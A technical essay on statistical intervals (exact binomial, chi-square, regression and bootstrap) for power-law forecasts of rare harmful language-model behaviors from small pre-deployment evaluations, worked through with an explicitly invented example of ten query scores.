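# Bootstrap, Likelihood and Bayesian Intervals for Power-Law Forecasts of Rare Language Model Behaviors

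## What is forecast, and what an honest interval promises

Before releasing a language model, developers run it on a set of queries, check the answers for an unwanted behavior, such as giving instructions for making a poison, and use the result to decide whether the model is ready. The test is far smaller than the use that follows. Anthropic's research summary *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares evaluations on thousands of examples with deployments that may handle billions of queries a day.

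Forecasting rare behaviors means estimating the risk in a large deployment from a small test. The forecast is usually a single number, and a developer who relies on it also needs to know how wrong it could be. An interval addresses this by giving a range meant to contain the true value in a stated share of cases, usually 95%. It is hard to check whether the range does so that often when only a handful of data points carry any information about the extremes.

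Suppose a model gives acceptable answers to 1,000 test queries and will then receive 1,000,000 queries in deployment. The number of test queries is the evaluation size, $m$, and the number of deployment queries is the deployment size, $n$.

### Why counting failures is not enough

Suppose each answer fails with probability $q$, independently of the others. A clean test, with no failures in $m$ trials, then has probability $(1-q)^m$. The 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

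$$(1-q)^m = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$, and statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. For 1,000 clean answers the bound is 0.30%. A model that failed at that rate would give about 3,000 bad answers in a million queries, so the clean test is compatible with anywhere from zero to about 3,000 failures per million.

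When failures are rare, a clean test barely separates safe models from unsafe ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works this out for AdvBench, a public set of 520 adversarial prompts. A model that fails once in 1,000 answers has a 59% chance of passing all 520, and a model that fails once in 100,000 has a 99.5% chance. In the example above, a model with a failure rate of one in a million would pass 99.9% of the time. Over a million queries, that model would produce one harmful output on average, as *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out, and it would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Lowering the upper bound to one in a million would take about three million clean trials. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces zero-failure bounds back to 1934 and cites work from 1993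 on the very large number of trials needed when failure rates are small.

The Clopper-Pearson interval handles the general case of $x$ failures in $m$ trials. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply it to repeated answers to one fixed prompt. Its upper limit $\bar q$ and lower limit $\underline q$ are the rates at which the observed count would just become surprising, and they solve

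$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{m}{k}\bar q^{\,k}(1-\bar q)^{m-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=x}^{m}\binom{m}{k}\underline q^{\,k}(1-\underline q)^{m-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2},$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the confidence level. The interval contains the true rate with probability at least $1-\alpha$, whatever that rate is and however few the trials. With no failures the lower limit is zero and the upper limit is $1-(\alpha/2)^{1/m}$, about $3.7/m$ at 95%, or 0.37% for 1,000 clean answers. This is a little higher than the rule of three because a two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on the upper side, where the rule of three spends the whole 5%.

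The textbook formula, an estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is useless when there are no failures, because it returns $0 \pm 0$. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) recounts how medical statisticians warned against reading zero events as zero risk and argued for exact binomial intervals instead. These intervals are exact only if the trials are independent. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) describes 456 runs of an AI agent on 114 tasks, with no violation of a particular rule. The upper bound on the violation rate is 0.66% if the runs are treated as independent, but 2.6% if the tasks are treated as the independent units.

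A tester can also make failures common on purpose. Importance sampling draws from a distribution that favors the bad cases, then reweights the results to correct for the bias. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* reports that importance sampling did best among the methods compared, on events that plain sampling would almost never have caught. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) works toward the rare event through a chain of milder ones, since on average only $Np$ of $N$ direct samples land in a region of probability $p$. But *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) observes that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during a test. That is one reason to extrapolate from ordinary queries, and to get more information from each one than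 a pass or a fail.

### Three risks to forecast

Language models pick their words partly at random, so one query can produce many different answers. The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a given behavior. Suppose a user asks which vegetable a beginner should plant, and the behavior is recommending turnips. If 12 of 10,000 sampled answers recommend turnips, the estimated elicitation probability is 0.0012. With only one sampled answer, the estimate would almost certainly have been zero.

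Such small probabilities are common in safety tests too. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. When the model gave only its most predictable answer, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful answer. After 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74.0% had drawn at least one. Estimating these probabilities gives a tester 1,000 different numbers to work with, instead of the 1,000 zeros that a count would have given.

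Let $p(x)$ be the elicitation probability of query $x$, and let $x_1,\dots,x_n$ be the deployment queries, drawn from the same distribution as the test queries. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines three quantities that a developer might want to forecast.

The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among the deployment queries, roughly the success rate of the best jailbreak anyone happens to try:

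$$\max_{1\le i\le n} p(x_i).$$

The behavior frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With $\tau=0.5$, it is the share of queries that produce the behavior more often than not:

$$\Pr_x\,[\,p(x)>\tau\,].$$

The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad output when the model answers each of the $n$ queries once:

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(1-p(x_i)\bigr).$$

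These quantities can differ greatly. If each of a million queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, the worst-query risk is one in a million and the behavior frequency above 0.5 is zero, yet the aggregate risk is 63%. If instead one query has probability 0.9 and the rest have zero, the worst-query risk and the aggregate risk are both 0.9. Filtering out that one query would eliminate the risk, whereas the first deployment has no particular query to filter because all of them are equally risky.

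All three depend on the tail quantile $Q(n)$, the level that a random query's elicitation probability reaches with probability $1/n$:

$$\Pr_x\,[\,p(x)\ge Q(n)\,]=\frac1n.$$

Jones and colleagues use $Q(n)$ as the forecast of worst-query risk. To forecast behavior frequency, they find the size $n'$ at which $Q(n')=\tau$ and report $1/n'$. To forecast aggregate risk, they simulate a deployment, drawing elicitation probabilities from the test data and, in the tail that the test data don't cover, from the forecast quantiles.

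Whatever the shape of the tail, the highest of $m$ observed values is at least $Q(n')$ with probability $1-(1-1/n')^m$. For $m=1{,}000$ queries, this probability stays above 95% only up to about $n'=334$, which matches the rule of three, and it falls to 0.1% at $n'=1{,}000{,}000$. Any claim about $Q(1{,}000{,}000)$ based on 1,000 queries therefore depends on an assumption about how the tail continues, and so does any interval for it.

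### A range for Q(n) is not a range for the worst query

A 95% confidence interval is a range for a fixed unknown, such as $Q(n)$, computed by a procedure whose ranges would contain the fixed value in 95% of many repetitions of the study. A 95% credible interval comes from Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior distribution over the unknown and updates it on the data. The interval holds 95% of the updated (posterior) probability. This probability is about the unknown itself, but it depends on the prior, and such intervals are not guaranteed to contain the true value in 95% of repeated studies. A prediction interval is a range for a future random outcome.

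$Q(n)$ and the behavior frequency are fixed properties of the model and its stream of queries. The worst-query risk and the aggregate risk also depend on which queries happen to arrive, so an interval for either has to be a prediction interval.

The difference is easy to underrate, because $Q(n)$ looks like "the worst of $n$." Suppose a developer knew $Q$ perfectly. The confidence interval for $Q(n)$ would shrink to a point. The worst of $n$ independent queries would still exceed it with probability

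$$1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^{n}\approx 1-e^{-1}\approx 63\%.$$

So the exact value of $Q(n)$, used as a forecast of the worst query, is too low almost two times in three. *Cross-validatory extreme value threshold selection and uncertainty* (2015) makes the same point about storms at sea, where the $N$-year return level, the counterpart of $Q(n)$, lies below the median of the highest value in $N$ years.

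The same algebra gives the spread of the worst query's value. Angell and colleagues write the chance that the worst of $n$ queries exceeds a threshold as one minus the $n$-th power of the chance that a single query stays at or below it. If the threshold is $Q(k)$, the worst query stays below it with probability $(1-1/k)^n\approx e^{-n/k}$. Setting this to 2.5% and 97.5% shows that, for a continuous distribution, the worst of 1,000,000 queries falls between $Q(271{,}000)$ and $Q(39{,}500{,}000)$ with probability 95%. The median is $Q(1{,}440{,}000)$. An upper bound that holds 95% of the time is $Q(19{,}500{,}000)$, which requires extrapolating more than another factor of ten beyond $Q(n)$. These values of $k$ don't depend on the shape of the tail, but the distances between the corresponding quantiles on the probability scale do.

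In practice nobody knows $Q$, so a prediction interval has to include both uncertainty about the tail and the randomness of the maximum itself. Schwarzer and Niekum treat $Q(n)$ as a fixed value near the random maximum, and show that the forecast error still contains a noise term even when the tail has exactly the assumed shape. *Predicting hazards of climate extremes* (2025) uses a predictive method for disaster losses because extrapolated quantiles may understate the uncertainty about future extremes. A Bayesian can account for both sources of uncertainty by averaging the distribution of the maximum over the posterior. The choice of summary also affects the forecast and the width of its interval. *Improved inference on risk measures for univariate extremes* (2020) compares the return level with the median and mean of the maximum, and finds that in heavy tails the mean is the largest and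 has the widest confidence intervals.

### Coverage, and which way a miss falls

Coverage is the share of repeated studies in which an interval contains the true value. An interval is honest if its coverage is at least the level it states. In a real deployment there is only one study and the true value is unknown, so researchers check coverage by simulation. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) simulates 1,000 evaluations, each using 3,000 random sessions from a known population of 4,961 recorded sessions. Because the population is known, researchers can calculate the exact probability of failure types not yet seen in each evaluation and compare it with the upper bound. The resulting coverage estimates have sampling error. With 1,000 simulated studies, a method whose true coverage is 95% will typically have an estimated coverage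 between 93.6% and 96.4%.

For safety, the useful figure is one-sided coverage, the share of studies in which the true value lies at or below the interval's upper limit. Intervals with the same 95% two-sided coverage can differ in one-sided coverage. An interval that misses equally often on both sides has one-sided coverage of 97.5%, which is what a reader would expect. If the true value is above the upper limit in every miss, one-sided coverage is only 95%.

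A forecast that is too high leads to a delay, an unnecessary filter or more testing, while one that is too low can expose the public to a dangerous model. Jones and colleagues single out underestimates because they give developers "a false sense of security." Kaur quantifies this asymmetry. A regulator who counts an unsafe release as 100 times worse than a needless delay, and who starts from even odds, needs evidence that shifts those odds by a factor of 100. Distinguishing a failure rate of one in 1,000 from half that rate then takes 9,204 prompts without a failure. For a rate of one in 10,000, it takes 92,097.

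The same reasoning suggests where to set an upper limit. If each unit of understatement causes $L$ times as much loss as a unit of overstatement, the $L/(1+L)$ quantile of the forecaster's distribution for the target minimizes expected loss. When the losses are equal, this is the median. A one-sided 95% bound corresponds to $L=19$, and Kaur's ratio of 100 corresponds to a bound of about 99%. A forecast that tends to run high can't replace such a bound. Schwarzer and Niekum object that the size of its over-prediction varies with the tail and the length of the extrapolation, so a deployer can't rely on it as a margin.

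However, an interval can have high coverage and still be uninformative. The interval from 0 to 1, for example, always contains the elicitation probability. The rule of three can be nearly as uninformative at deployment scale. A bound of 0.30% per answer is honest, but over a million queries it allows an aggregate risk indistinguishable from 100%. Once a method has shown adequate coverage, wider intervals should count against it.

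Conformal prediction builds prediction intervals from the ranks of held-out data and guarantees coverage with almost no assumptions. *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) notes that this guarantee fails once the permitted error rate drops below $1/(n_c+1)$, where $n_c$ is the number of held-out points. With 1,000 points, that limit is roughly one in a thousand. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) handles lower error rates by adding a model of the tail and a conservative margin. At high confidence levels, its intervals had much better coverage than classical conformal intervals in simulations and river-flow forecasts. However, the method lacks the finite-sample guarantee, and its intervals can be wider than necessary for some lighter tails.

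Jones and colleagues forecast with the Gumbel-tail method, which fits a straight line to the ten riskiest test queries and extends it. They gave no interval and left uncertainty estimates to later work. Standard ways to get an interval include refitting the line to resampled or simulated data (the nonparametric and parametric bootstrap), collecting the values of $Q(n)$ compatible with the data (profile likelihood), and computing a posterior. All of them would use only about ten points, and those points are correlated even when the queries are independent, because if the tenth-highest value is large, the nine above it must be larger. Which of these methods keep their stated coverage under these conditions, when the forecast extends two or three orders of magnitude beyond the test?

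## The power-law fit to the ten riskiest queries

All of the candidate intervals surround the same straight line, which is fitted to ten points. They must be wide enough to reflect the real uncertainty, which depends on how those ten points arise and how far the line extends beyond them.

### The method, step by step

The Gumbel-tail method of Jones and colleagues starts from the elicitation probabilities of the $m$ test queries and ends with an estimate of $Q(n)$.

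1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every test query. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the model assigns to one specific harmful answer, which takes a single pass through the model. Where any correct answer should count, they sampled 100 answers per query, or 500 if fewer than ten queries had shown the behavior at all.
2. Convert each probability to an elicitation score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. All logarithms are natural.
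3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest and keep the top ten, $\psi_{(1)}\ge\dots\ge\psi_{(10)}$.
4. Give each of the ten a survival probability, the estimated share of all queries that score higher. For the $i$-th highest of $m$ scores, the obvious estimate is $i/m$.
5. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi)= a\psi+b$, by ordinary least squares, with the score on the horizontal axis. The slope $a$ is negative because higher scores are rarer.
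6. Extend the line to the survival probability $1/n$, read off the score there, and convert it back with $p=\exp(-e^{-\psi})$.

The score maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the conversion in step 6 gives a valid probability for any score on the fitted line. A probability of 0.001 has a score of −1.93, a probability of 0.5 has a score of 0.37, and a probability of 0.99 has a score of 4.60. A modest change in the score can mean a large change in risk, because adding $\log 2\approx 0.69$ to a score takes the square root of the probability. Two such steps raise a probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 0.1.

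Suppose a developer tests $m=1{,}000$ queries and wants a forecast for $n=100{,}000$. The table below lists the ten highest scores. These scores are invented, so no figure derived from them is a published result.

| Rank | Score | Elicitation probability | Gap to next score | Rank × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.15 | 4.25% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | −1.45 | 1.41% | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 3 | −1.60 | 0.71% | 0.10 | 0.30 |
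| 4 | −1.70 | 0.42% | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| 5 | −1.78 | 0.27% | 0.06 | 0.30 |
| 6 | −1.84 | 0.18% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 7 | −1.89 | 0.13% | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| 8 | −1.93 | 0.10% | 0.04 | 0.32 |
| 9 | −1.97 | 0.077% | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 10 | −2.00 | 0.062% | | |

Least squares gives a slope of −2.74 and an intercept of −10.13. The line reaches a survival probability of one in 100,000 at a score of 0.50, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 0.55. The riskiest of the 1,000 test queries produces the behavior about 4% of the time, but the fit predicts that one query in 100,000 will produce it more than half the time.

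### Where the straight line comes from

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws, suitably rescaled, follows one of three limiting distributions. One of them is the Gumbel distribution, with location $\mu$ and scale $\beta$:

$$F(x)=\exp\!\left(-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}\right).$$

Far out in the tail the inner exponential is tiny. Writing it as $\epsilon$ and using $1-e^{-\epsilon}\approx\epsilon$, the survival probability becomes

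$$S(x)=1-F(x)\approx e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}, \qquad \log S(x)\approx-\frac{x}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta}.$$

This is a straight line with slope $a=-1/\beta$. At a survival probability of 1%, the approximation changes $\log S$ by only 0.005.

The scores themselves need not follow a Gumbel distribution. If only the maximum of $N$ scores does, then $F(x)^N$ has the Gumbel form, where $F$ is now the distribution of a single score. Taking logarithms gives $N\log F(x)\approx-e^{-(x-\mu)/\beta}$, and since $\log F\approx-S$ when $S$ is small,

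$$\log S(x)\approx-\frac{x}{\beta}+\frac{\mu}{\beta}-\log N.$$

The slope is the same and only the intercept has changed. A straight line in $\log S$ means that the amounts by which scores exceed a high threshold follow an exponential distribution. Their mean is the tail scale, $\sigma=-1/a$.

The tail quantile on the score scale, $Q_\psi(n)$, is the score with survival probability $1/n$. Substituting it into the line gives

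$$-\log n=a\,Q_\psi(n)+b, \qquad Q_\psi(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}.$$

The first expression is equation 4 of Jones and colleagues. Their equation 5 should match the second expression, but it has $\log n-b$ in place of $\log n+b$. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) give the correct form in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*. In the running example, the misprinted version gives an elicitation probability of 0.9996 instead of 0.55. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because Jones and colleagues could hardly have reached the accuracy they report by using it.

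Converting back to probabilities gives the power law:

$$-\log Q(n)=e^{-Q_\psi(n)}=e^{b/a}\,n^{-\sigma}.$$

The left side is the log-loss of the unwanted behavior on the query at that quantile, which is lower when the model is more likely to produce the behavior. It falls as a power of the number of queries, with the tail scale as the exponent. In the running example, the fitted law is $40.6\,n^{-0.365}$, so each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides $-\log Q(n)$ by about 2.3.

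Jones and colleagues argue by analogy that elicitation scores should have a Gumbel tail rather than one of the other two kinds. In the scaling laws of language model training, the logarithm of a model's loss falls steadily with the logarithm of computing power. Picking the worst of $n$ queries is also a kind of optimization, so the log-loss of the worst query might fall with $n$ in the same way. This analogy is only a reason to try the line. Their plots give more direct support. When they measured elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling, many of the extreme quantiles, though not all, lay close to a line for large enough $n$.

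A Gumbel limit for the maximum also does not make the log survival probability linear throughout the tail. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, the maximum of normally distributed scores converges to a Gumbel distribution too, yet their log survival probability keeps bending downward, roughly as $-x^2/2$. The limit guarantees only an approximately straight line near the $N$ at which the maximum was taken, whereas the forecast needs the same line to hold at an $N$ a hundred times larger. The calculations that follow assume that the tail is exactly exponential, so the only remaining error comes from having ten points.

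### Why the ten points move together

The mathematician Alfréd Rényi found a way to write sorted exponential data that shows exactly how sorting makes independent scores depend on each other. *Generalized least-squares estimators for the thickness of heavy tails* (Aban and Meerschaert, 2004) uses it to find the best way to fit a heavy tail.

Start at the tenth-highest score. In an exponential tail, the nine scores above it exceed it by independent exponential amounts with mean $\sigma$. The smallest of nine such amounts has mean $\sigma/9$, and that is the gap between the tenth score and the ninth. An exponential distribution has no memory, so the eight scores above the ninth again exceed it by fresh exponential amounts with mean $\sigma$, and the next gap averages $\sigma/8$. Repeating the argument up to the top gives

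$$\psi_{(j)}-\psi_{(j+1)}=\frac{\sigma E_j}{j}, \qquad \psi_{(i)}=\psi_{(10)}+\sigma\sum_{j=i}^{9}\frac{E_j}{j},$$

where $E_1,\dots,E_9$ are independent exponential variables with mean 1 and standard deviation 1.

Each score is a sum of gaps, and neighboring scores share most of them. The top score contains all nine gaps and the second-highest contains eight of the same nine. If the gap between the sixth and fifth scores happens to be large, the top five all move up together. On the plot they still look like a neat line, shifted sideways, so a reader can't detect the shift from the line's smoothness.

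For an exponential sample of 1,000, the correlation is 0.63 between the two highest scores and 0.95 between the ninth and tenth highest. The standard deviation of the top score is $1.28\sigma$, four times the tenth score's $0.32\sigma$.

The noisiest point also has the most influence on the line, because it lies farthest from the others. Suppose the riskiest query in the running example had scored −0.85 instead of −1.15, which corresponds to an elicitation probability of 9.6% instead of 4.3%. The top gap would widen by 0.30, an unremarkable change of about one standard deviation, and the forecast would rise from 0.55 to 0.75. The influence of this point explains the sensitivity to the particular evaluation set that Jones and colleagues acknowledge in forecasts based on ten queries.

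The last column of the table gives each gap multiplied by its rank. These products should be nine independent draws from an exponential distribution with mean and standard deviation $\sigma$. The values in this example are unusually regular, running only from 0.27 to 0.32. Real data would scatter far more, with some values near zero and some at two or three times the average.

### The regression's own error estimate

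Jones and colleagues measured how much their forecasts vary by splitting a pool of up to 100,000 queries into many separate evaluation and deployment sets and making a forecast for each. A developer with 1,000 queries has only one evaluation set and one forecast, so can't measure this variation the same way. The closest thing to an error bar is the standard error that statistics programs report with a fitted slope.

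In the running example, the program's standard error for the slope is 0.061, or 2.2% of the slope. An ordinary 95% interval for the slope then puts the elicitation probability at $n=100{,}000$ between 0.51 and 0.59. This is implausibly precise for a hundredfold extrapolation from ten queries. The interval is too narrow because the program calculates the standard error from the scatter of the points around the line, assuming that each point departs from the line independently and by a similar typical amount. Sorted scores break both assumptions. Most of the error in the slope comes from shifts that the points share, and these leave very little scatter around the line.

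Economists check whether city sizes follow a power law by sorting the cities by population, regressing the logarithm of each city's rank on the logarithm of its population, and taking the slope as the exponent. The Gumbel-tail fit is the same regression, with the score in place of log population. It divides the ranks by $m$, which only shifts the intercept because $\log(i/m)=\log i-\log m$. In *The Q-Q estimator and heavy tails*, Kratz and Resnick (1996) studied the regression of log size on log rank and applied it to telecommunications data.

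Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *RANK-1/2*, worked out the correct error for this regression. When the data have an exact power-law tail and the fit uses the $k$ largest observations, the standard error of the slope is approximately

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{k}}\times|\text{slope}|$$

for large $k$. At $k=10$ this is 45% of the slope, twenty times the error printed for the running example.

Their simulations show that the printed standard error is too small even when the fit uses many more than ten points. Across 10,000 simulated datasets of 2,000 observations each, fits to the 50 largest observations gave an average printed standard error of 0.024, but the slope's actual standard deviation was 0.185. With the 500 largest, the figures were 0.004 and 0.063. Adding points worsens the understatement, from a factor of about 8 to about 16, because the printed error shrinks faster than the real one.

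The factor of twenty in the running example is partly due to its tidy gaps. Rényi's representation gives the typical case for ten points from an exponential tail. With the axes swapped, the estimated tail scale is a weighted sum of the gaps, so its mean and variance have exact formulas. Its real standard deviation is about 40% of the average estimate, close to the 45% given by the large-sample formula, while the printed standard error is typically about 12%. The printed value therefore usually understates the error by a factor of three to four, and understates it most when the points fall very close to a straight line. A high $R^2$ (0.996 in the running example) is not evidence that the slope is accurate.

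Replacing the printed standard error with 45% of the estimate is a large improvement, but it doesn't settle what the interval should be. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, which here is 88% of the estimate. If the developer first removes a bias in the ranks, described below, and then applies this range to the slope, the forecast runs from 0.11 to above 0.999. Doing the same with the tail scale, which is one over the slope and has the same relative error in large samples, gives 0.01 to 0.80. The two intervals would agree in a large sample, but with only ten queries the upper limit depends heavily on which of two equivalent ways of writing the line the developer uses.

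### The half-rank correction

The regression is also biased because of where it places the points vertically. By Rényi's representation, the average score at rank $i$ falls on an exact straight line if the vertical coordinate is the harmonic number $H_{i-1}=1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac1{i-1}$, with $H_0=0$. The logarithm of the rank approximates this poorly near the top. Between ranks 1 and 10, the harmonic numbers rise by 2.83 but $\log i$ rises by only 2.30, and most of the shortfall is between the first two ranks. This compresses the points vertically, which makes the fitted line too flat and overstates how fast risk grows with $n$.

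Gabaix and Ibragimov show that subtracting a constant $c$ from each rank changes the average relative error of the slope to

$$\frac{(2c-1)\log^2 k}{4k}$$

plus smaller terms. With plain ranks, $c=0$ and $k=10$, the slope comes out about 13% too flat. The leading term vanishes at $c=\tfrac12$, because $\log(i-\tfrac12)$ follows the harmonic numbers more closely than any other shifted logarithm does. Between ranks 1 and 10 it rises by 2.94. In their simulations with the 50 largest observations and a true slope of 1, plain ranks gave 0.924 on average and corrected ranks gave 1.011.

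In the running example, the half-rank correction lowers the tail scale from 0.37 to 0.29 and the forecast from 0.55 to 0.37. It also reduces the printed standard error from 2.2% to 0.8% of the slope, because the corrected points lie even closer to a line, but the real error stays at about 40%.

Whether this bias affects the published forecasts is less certain, because Jones and colleagues don't define the survival probability that they pair with each score. Schwarzer and Niekum report it as $i/m$, but use $i/(m+1)$ themselves. Dividing by $m+1$ instead of $m$ shifts every point by the same tiny amount and doesn't change the slope, so either choice has the full bias of plain ranks.

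If the published forecasts did use plain ranks, the effect is considerable. For an exact exponential tail with $k=10$, $m=1{,}000$ and $n=100{,}000$, Rényi's representation gives an average estimated tail scale of 1.21 times the true one when the regression's axes are swapped. The average forecast is then $1.4\sigma$ above $Q_\psi(n)$, or 0.43 on the score axis if $\sigma$ is 0.30. Jones and colleagues did not swap the axes, which gives the swapped estimate divided by $R^2$, so their estimate can only be higher. With corrected ranks, the swapped regression gives an average scale of 0.97 times the true one and an average forecast $0.2\sigma$ below $Q_\psi(n)$.

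Schwarzer and Niekum find the same bias by a different method. They split the forecast error into parts, one of which is a rank term equal to the local tail scale times a random quantity whose distribution depends only on $k$ and $n/m$. At $k=10$ and $n/m=100$, the rank term is positive on average, even though they compare the forecast with the actual worst query, which is on average $0.58\sigma$ above $Q_\psi(n)$. They regard the bias as favorable to safety. Jones and colleagues report that their forecasts tend to be slightly high and that the excess grows with the length of the forecast. A slope that is too flat would produce this pattern, but so would a tail that bends downward, so the plotting rule is only a possible cause.

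The upward bias matters more for an interval than a cautious developer might think, because an interval centered on a forecast that is too high can have a lower limit above the true value. Its upper limit is also high, so it may do well on one-sided coverage but badly on two-sided coverage. The good one-sided coverage depends on the tail not bending upward.

### An exact interval for an exponential tail

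Ordinary regression goes wrong because it ignores the correlations among the sorted scores. Aban and Meerschaert put them in. They used generalized least squares, which weights the points according to their variances and correlations, and found that the best linear unbiased estimate of the tail scale is the mean excess over the lowest score in the fit:

$$\hat\sigma=\frac19\sum_{i=1}^{9}\left(\psi_{(i)}-\psi_{(10)}\right)=\frac19\sum_{j=1}^{9}j\left(\psi_{(j)}-\psi_{(j+1)}\right).$$

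The two sums are equal because the gap below rank $j$ is part of the excess of each of the $j$ scores above it. The second form makes the result plausible, because the gaps multiplied by their ranks are nine independent observations with mean $\sigma$, and averaging them is the natural way to estimate $\sigma$. For power-law data on a log scale, this is the estimator Hill published in 1975, except that his original version divided by $k$. Aban and Meerschaert also prove that no other unbiased estimator of any kind has a smaller variance.

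In the running example, the mean excess is 0.30. Its standard error is exactly $\sigma/3$, or about 33% of $\sigma$, compared with about 40% of $\sigma$ for the regression. The regression has twice the variance of the mean excess in large samples, and about 1.5 times the variance at ten points with corrected ranks. The mean excess is also less sensitive to the riskiest query. Raising the top score to −0.85, as before, moves its forecast from 0.39 to 0.47, while the regression's forecast moved from 0.55 to 0.75.

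The exact distribution of the mean excess follows at once. The nine excesses add up to $\sigma(E_1+\dots+E_9)$, and twice a sum of nine unit exponentials has a chi-square distribution with 18 degrees of freedom:

$$\frac{18\,\hat\sigma}{\sigma}\sim\chi^2_{18}.$$

A chi-square variable with 18 degrees of freedom lies between 8.23 and 31.53 with probability 95%. Solving for $\sigma$ gives

$$\frac{18}{31.53}\,\hat\sigma\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;\frac{18}{8.23}\,\hat\sigma, \qquad\text{or}\qquad 0.57\,\hat\sigma\;\le\;\sigma\;\le\;2.19\,\hat\sigma.$$

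For the running example, the interval for the tail scale runs from 0.17 to 0.65. It rightly extends much further above the estimate than below it, because ten scores from a long tail can easily fail to include a very high one. The textbook interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors is symmetric, running from $0.35\,\hat\sigma$ to $1.65\,\hat\sigma$. It covers the true tail scale about 90% of the time, and in nearly every miss the true value is above the upper limit, which leads to an underestimate of risk.

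To forecast from the mean excess, start at the tenth score, which about $10/m$ of all queries exceed, and continue along the exponential tail:

$$Q_\psi(n)=\psi_{(10)}+\sigma\log\frac{10\,n}{m}.$$

The deployment is 100 times the size of the test, but the extrapolation runs from the top 1% of queries to the top 0.001%, a factor of 1,000. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so any error in the tail scale $\hat\sigma$ produces an error 6.9 times as large in the forecast score. With $\hat\sigma=0.30$, the forecast score is 0.06 and the elicitation probability is 0.39. The lower and upper limits for $\sigma$, 0.17 and 0.65, give probabilities of 0.10 and 0.92. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the probability is 0.87.

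This treats the tenth score as the exact 1% quantile, which it is only on average. In 95% of evaluations, the true share of queries above the tenth-highest of 1,000 scores lies between 0.48% and 1.70%. Aban and Meerschaert prove that the tenth score and the sum of the excesses above it are independent, which makes it easy to allow for both errors together. Doing so barely changes the limits, which still round to 0.10 and 0.92, because almost all the uncertainty comes from the tail scale.

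The interval from 0.10 to 0.92 is wide, but even its lower limit is more than twice the highest elicitation probability in the test, so a query much worse than any tested is likely to turn up. Ten scores are too few to show whether such a query would produce the behavior one time in ten or nine times in ten. The interval based on the printed regression error was narrower, from 0.51 to 0.59, but it excluded the best estimate of 0.39.

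If the fit always uses ten points, more testing helps only by shortening the extrapolation. The factors 0.57 and 2.19 depend only on how many scores enter the fit, so a developer who runs 10,000 queries instead of 1,000 knows the tail scale no more precisely in relative terms. The logarithm, however, falls from 6.9 to 4.6, which makes the interval for the score a third narrower for the same estimated tail scale.

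Fitting the top 50 scores instead of the top 10 narrows the interval without requiring more queries, and the factors become 0.77 and 1.35. But the fit then assumes that the tail is exponential over the top 5% of the 1,000 queries instead of the top 1%. If it isn't, the interval becomes narrow around the wrong value.

The same concern is the main argument for keeping the regression. Aban and Meerschaert caution that real data rarely fit the assumed form exactly, even in the tail, and they do not establish how well the mean excess performs when the form is only approximate. Gabaix and Ibragimov mention preliminary results, not included in their paper, suggesting that the rank regression is the more robust of the two. A developer may reasonably accept a larger variance in exchange for robustness, provided the error bar reflects the regression's actual variance.

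The chi-square interval has exactly 95% coverage for the tail scale when the queries are independent, their elicitation probabilities are known without error, and the tail above the tenth score is exponential. It is therefore a benchmark for the bootstrap, likelihood and Bayesian intervals. Under the same conditions, if a method's upper limit for the tail scale is typically well below 2.19 times the mean excess, the limit is lower than nine independent gaps can justify, unless the method uses other information, such as a prior.

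## What theory says about bootstrap intervals

The chi-square interval is exact for one estimator, the mean excess. A developer who fits the regression line needs another way to find its error, and the usual general-purpose tool is the bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979. It simulates repeating the study many times, which would be impractical in reality. The developer creates thousands of artificial datasets, computes the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results to measure the estimate's error.

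How well the bootstrap works depends on how the developer makes the artificial data. The developer can redraw the ten plotted points, shuffle the residuals around the fitted line, redraw all 1,000 queries, or simulate new scores from the fitted tail.

### Resampling the points or the residuals

The simplest scheme draws ten of the plotted points with replacement, each point keeping its score and its survival probability, and refits the line. But the ten points lie close to one line, so any selection from them gives nearly the same line. In the running example, the line changes most when a resample omits the riskiest query, which happens in about 35% of resamples. A fit to the other nine points has a slope of −2.93 instead of −2.74 and forecasts an elicitation probability of 0.49 instead of 0.55. That is a 7% change in the slope, while the real standard error is about 40%.

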